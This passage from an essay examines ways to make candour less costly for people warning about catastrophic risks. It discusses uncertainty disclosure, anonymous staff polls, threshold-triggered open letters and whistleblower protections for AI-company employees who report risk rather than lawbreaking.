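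### Making candour cheaper

Advocates would have less reason to hold back if candour did them less harm. Someone who can't fully explain a belief can call it a hunch instead of having to defend or hide it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in five experiments that admitting uncertainty about a statistic reduced people's trust only slightly, and that a numerical range reduced it less than a vague verbal warning. Those experiments dealt with figures such as unemployment, so trust might fall further for a guess about extinction.

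Writers who hold a text to a strict standard of evidence can say so. A policy paper might state, "We cover only harms with documented cases, and we think some of the others are worse." The writers could then keep the argument that is easiest to defend without implying that it is their main fear. No experiment seems to have tested such notices. Readers can miss them, as some may have missed the IPCC's caveat about its sea-level range, so the notice should appear next to the headline claim.

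Anonymous polls address a different problem, which is that people misjudge their colleagues' views. The Saudi experiment suggests that such polls work best among people who know each other, so an advocacy group could poll its staff, or a congressional committee could poll its members.

A letter that stays secret until enough people have signed it helps those who are willing to speak but not to go first. In Granovetter's second crowd of 100, only one person speaks, because nobody is willing to be second. Suppose an organiser promises to publish a letter only if it gets 50 signatures. Anyone who needs 49 or fewer others to join them can sign safely, and the crowd has exactly 50 such people. Once the letter appears, the person who was waiting for 50 others can join, then the one waiting for 51, and so on until all 100 have signed.

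The arithmetic depends on people trusting the organiser and nobody leaking the list. Laboratory experiments give the principle some support, because people contribute more to a shared project when they get their money back if it falls short of its target. But an organiser who needs many signatures has a reason to make the wording vague, as the 2023 statement on extinction showed.

Whistleblower protection reduces the harm an employer can do. Suppose an employee values speaking at 3 and would lose 100 from retaliation. They could accept up to a 3% chance of retaliation. If protection cut the loss to 20, they could accept up to 15%. But most former OpenAI staff didn't sign the 2024 letter even after the company had dropped its exit terms. A law can protect an employee's equity, but it can't make a future employer hire them or stop old friends from avoiding them.

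Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken a rule. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives but didn't allege that it had broken one. The signers of the 2024 letter asked companies to protect warnings about risk as well as reports of illegal conduct. If companies agreed, an employee would be protected when telling a regulator, "I think there's a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone," even if the company had broken no law.
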